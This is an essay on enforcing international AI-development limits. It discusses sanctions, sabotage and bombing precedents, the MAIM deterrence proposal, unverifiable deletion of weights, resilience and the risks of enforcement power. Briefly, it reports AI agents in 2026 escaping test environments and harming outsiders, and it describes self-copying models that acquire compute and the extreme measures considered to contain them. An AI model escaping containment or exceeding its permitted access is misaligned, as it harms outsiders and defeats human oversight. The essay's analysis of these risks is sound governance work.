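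The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days of North Korea's test and tightened them over the next decade until they covered most of the country's exports. North Korea carried out five more tests, and by 2025 it had an estimated 50 warheads.

Inspectors found evidence of a violation 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. The heavy penalties came only when North Korea already had a bomb, and its leaders evidently valued the weapons more than trade. The United States had considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but feared a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. Governments would have less time to hesitate over a violation of an AI agreement. North Korea took more than three years to test a bomb after leaving the treaty, while a state with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a month of leaving an AI agreement.

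Sanctions have sometimes worked better. Restrictions on Iran's oil and banks in 2012 helped bring about the 2015 agreement, although that took three years. Sanctions that slow can't stop a month-long training run, so they can only deter one, and only if the violator expects them and cares about them.

### What sabotage and bombing achieved

Governments have used sabotage when they wanted faster results with less risk of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several precedents, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

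AI developers could also recover quickly from a corrupted training run by going back to a checkpoint. A worm that destroyed chips would be more damaging, but MIRI expects operators would notice and turn off the power before it spread through all their hardware, which might come from several makers. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

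Bombing can destroy more, as Israel and the United States showed in June 2025 when they attacked Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that the attacks had set Iran's program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Shortly before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026, inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites and could not confirm where that uranium was.

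The attackers had unusually good information about the sites because inspectors had been visiting them for years. Even so, the attacks destroyed equipment without gaining control of the material, and other governments now know less about the programme than before. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 may have had an even worse effect. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme, which inspectors later missed.

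A strike on a data centre might cause a longer delay than a strike on centrifuges. Iran can build its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced chips, and a good chip register would make destroyed chips hard to replace. But the partly trained model could survive if its owner had stored a checkpoint elsewhere. If the training run were 90% complete, a second cluster would need to do only the last 10%.

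### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Sanctions and inspections normally depend on an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that could start without one. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate everyone else or lose control of the AI. Each power would threaten to sabotage such a project, and each would hold back from building its own because it expected the others to carry out the threat. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

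The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine of deterring nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, governments would instead threaten to wreck an AI project before it is finished. They would escalate in stages, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to assets unrelated to AI. Governments would explain these stages to each other in advance so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They could build data centres far from cities to reduce casualties, and later add inspections and shared off-switches. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems did all the research on their successors.

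This plan may not meet the deterrence condition. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses roughly as much by halting its project as by letting a rival destroy it. If losing the project is the only penalty, a state may as well try. MIRI argues that the threat would therefore have to extend to things other than AI, which makes a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn others of its intentions.

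Misjudging a rival's intentions may be the greater danger. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China buys large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a superintelligence project and attacks. American agencies could also miss a real project that relied on better methods instead of more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly surprised senior officials in January 2025. A government that knows its rival may attack on such uncertain evidence has a reason to attack first. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who learns how far a project has progressed may also be able to steal its methods.

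MIRI also points out a circular problem. The proposal uses the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the main governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work, and warns that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". Even a public understanding between Washington and Beijing might not restrain a general who never accepted it.

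Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives this some support, noting that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when a rival threatened to overtake them. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. MAIM may well be safer than a race in which nobody has discussed the rules. It looks worse than an agreement with inspectors and a compute threshold, which would give governments a clearer line and better evidence of who had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would lead to such an agreement.

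In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney roughly estimates the odds of MAIM working if the United States leads and China makes the threats. Delaney puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence first, a 60% chance on China then acting forcefully enough to matter, and a 60% chance on the United States giving way. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each of its three steps is fairly likely.

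MAIM also conflicts with protecting models from theft. Delaney notes that people who favour it might not want laboratories to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels, because rivals have to be able to see into each other's projects and disrupt them. The security weaknesses that allow this would help a spy copy the weights. The threat to disrupt a project also depends on a large target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, but 100 chips in a shipping container are small and cool enough.

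### No remedy for copied weights

Governments can sometimes reverse a nuclear violation. When Libya gave up its secret programme in 2003, American aircraft carried its centrifuge parts and weapon designs to the United States. Inspectors could confirm that the equipment was gone, and Libya would have needed years to rebuild it.

A government that surrendered a forbidden model couldn't give the same proof. Barnett calls the verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. During training, developers normally spread copies across many chips and save checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof records of the run, someone could recover the weights by measuring side effects of the hardware's operation, such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett would therefore keep the developer under surveillance after the discovery and monitor what its chips run.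 That might still fail if someone copied the weights before the surveillance began.

Prison, sanctions or an air strike can't undo a theft of model weights. These penalties are useful only if they deter theft, and they may do little to deter a spy who expects to be safely abroad.

A model that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered extreme measures against such a system, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

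### Preparing society for dangerous models

Some researchers conclude that governments should focus mainly on limiting the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many different defences and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected of these, to become central.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made the fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They define resilience as society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. It includes early warning systems, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for people who defend computer networks. They would defend against biological attacks by restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether or not the attacker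 uses AI.

They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few developers because the knowledge to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think such limits leave society badly exposed if they fail. A government that relied on keeping a model secret might neglect other defences and be unprepared when someone leaked the weights. If thousands of businesses used the same few approved models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it everywhere. This is a good argument for preparing even if governments adopt a ban, because no security system can guarantee that an insider will never copy a model.

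Treaty advocates reply that resilience doesn't help against loss of control. A society can learn from a cyberattack and repair the damage, but a system that far exceeds human abilities might anticipate or prevent the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access might help contain a superintelligence, and that releasing open models, which they favour for resilience, could make one harder to control. But they regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative. They expect companies to test a system in less important work before trusting it with anything critical, and to treat deception as an engineering problem.

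The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. They happened during tests, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect developers to discover faults, and the affected organisations recovered. But the agents got out of the test environments and harmed outsiders, so testing won't necessarily keep such faults inside a laboratory. The choice between resilience and a ban depends mainly on whether a later failure of this kind could be irreparable.

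Much of the resilience programme is worth having either way, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of early warning and incident reports. The conflict is over open models, because publishing the weights of powerful models gives defenders more tools but permanently rules out banning those models.

### The power that enforcers would hold

Another objection is that enforcement could succeed and still do great harm. Uranium inspectors can check a power station without learning anything about the people who use its electricity. AI chips are general-purpose tools that businesses, researchers and private users rely on, so monitoring the chips closely can mean monitoring what those people do. An authority able to turn off any large cluster could also turn off a political opponent's, and a government that was already weakening its courts and elections could use that power to stay in office permanently.

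Aguirre disputes that limits on compute require such surveillance. Because so few companies make the chips, regulators could work mainly through them and measure only how much computing large clusters did, without seeing data or models. They could also publish the monitoring software so that anyone could check what it recorded. This is plausible for a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which concerns a few companies and very large sites, but much less so at 10<sup>24</sup>, where inspectors would have to look for clusters that fit in an ordinary room. Narayanan and Kapoor expect increasingly "draconian measures" as training costs fall, and algorithmic progress does push any fixed ban toward them.

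Negotiators could reduce abuse by dividing enforcement power. Scher and colleagues would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve large training runs, which would stop either government from approving its own runs alone. This would also let the two governments control what everyone else could build, and other countries might see little difference between a safety rule and a shared monopoly. An uncontrolled race could concentrate power too, if one company or state reached superintelligence first. Citizens would still need courts, legislatures or independent auditors able to overrule the enforcers, but those bodies would have very little time to act if a training run had to be stopped within days.
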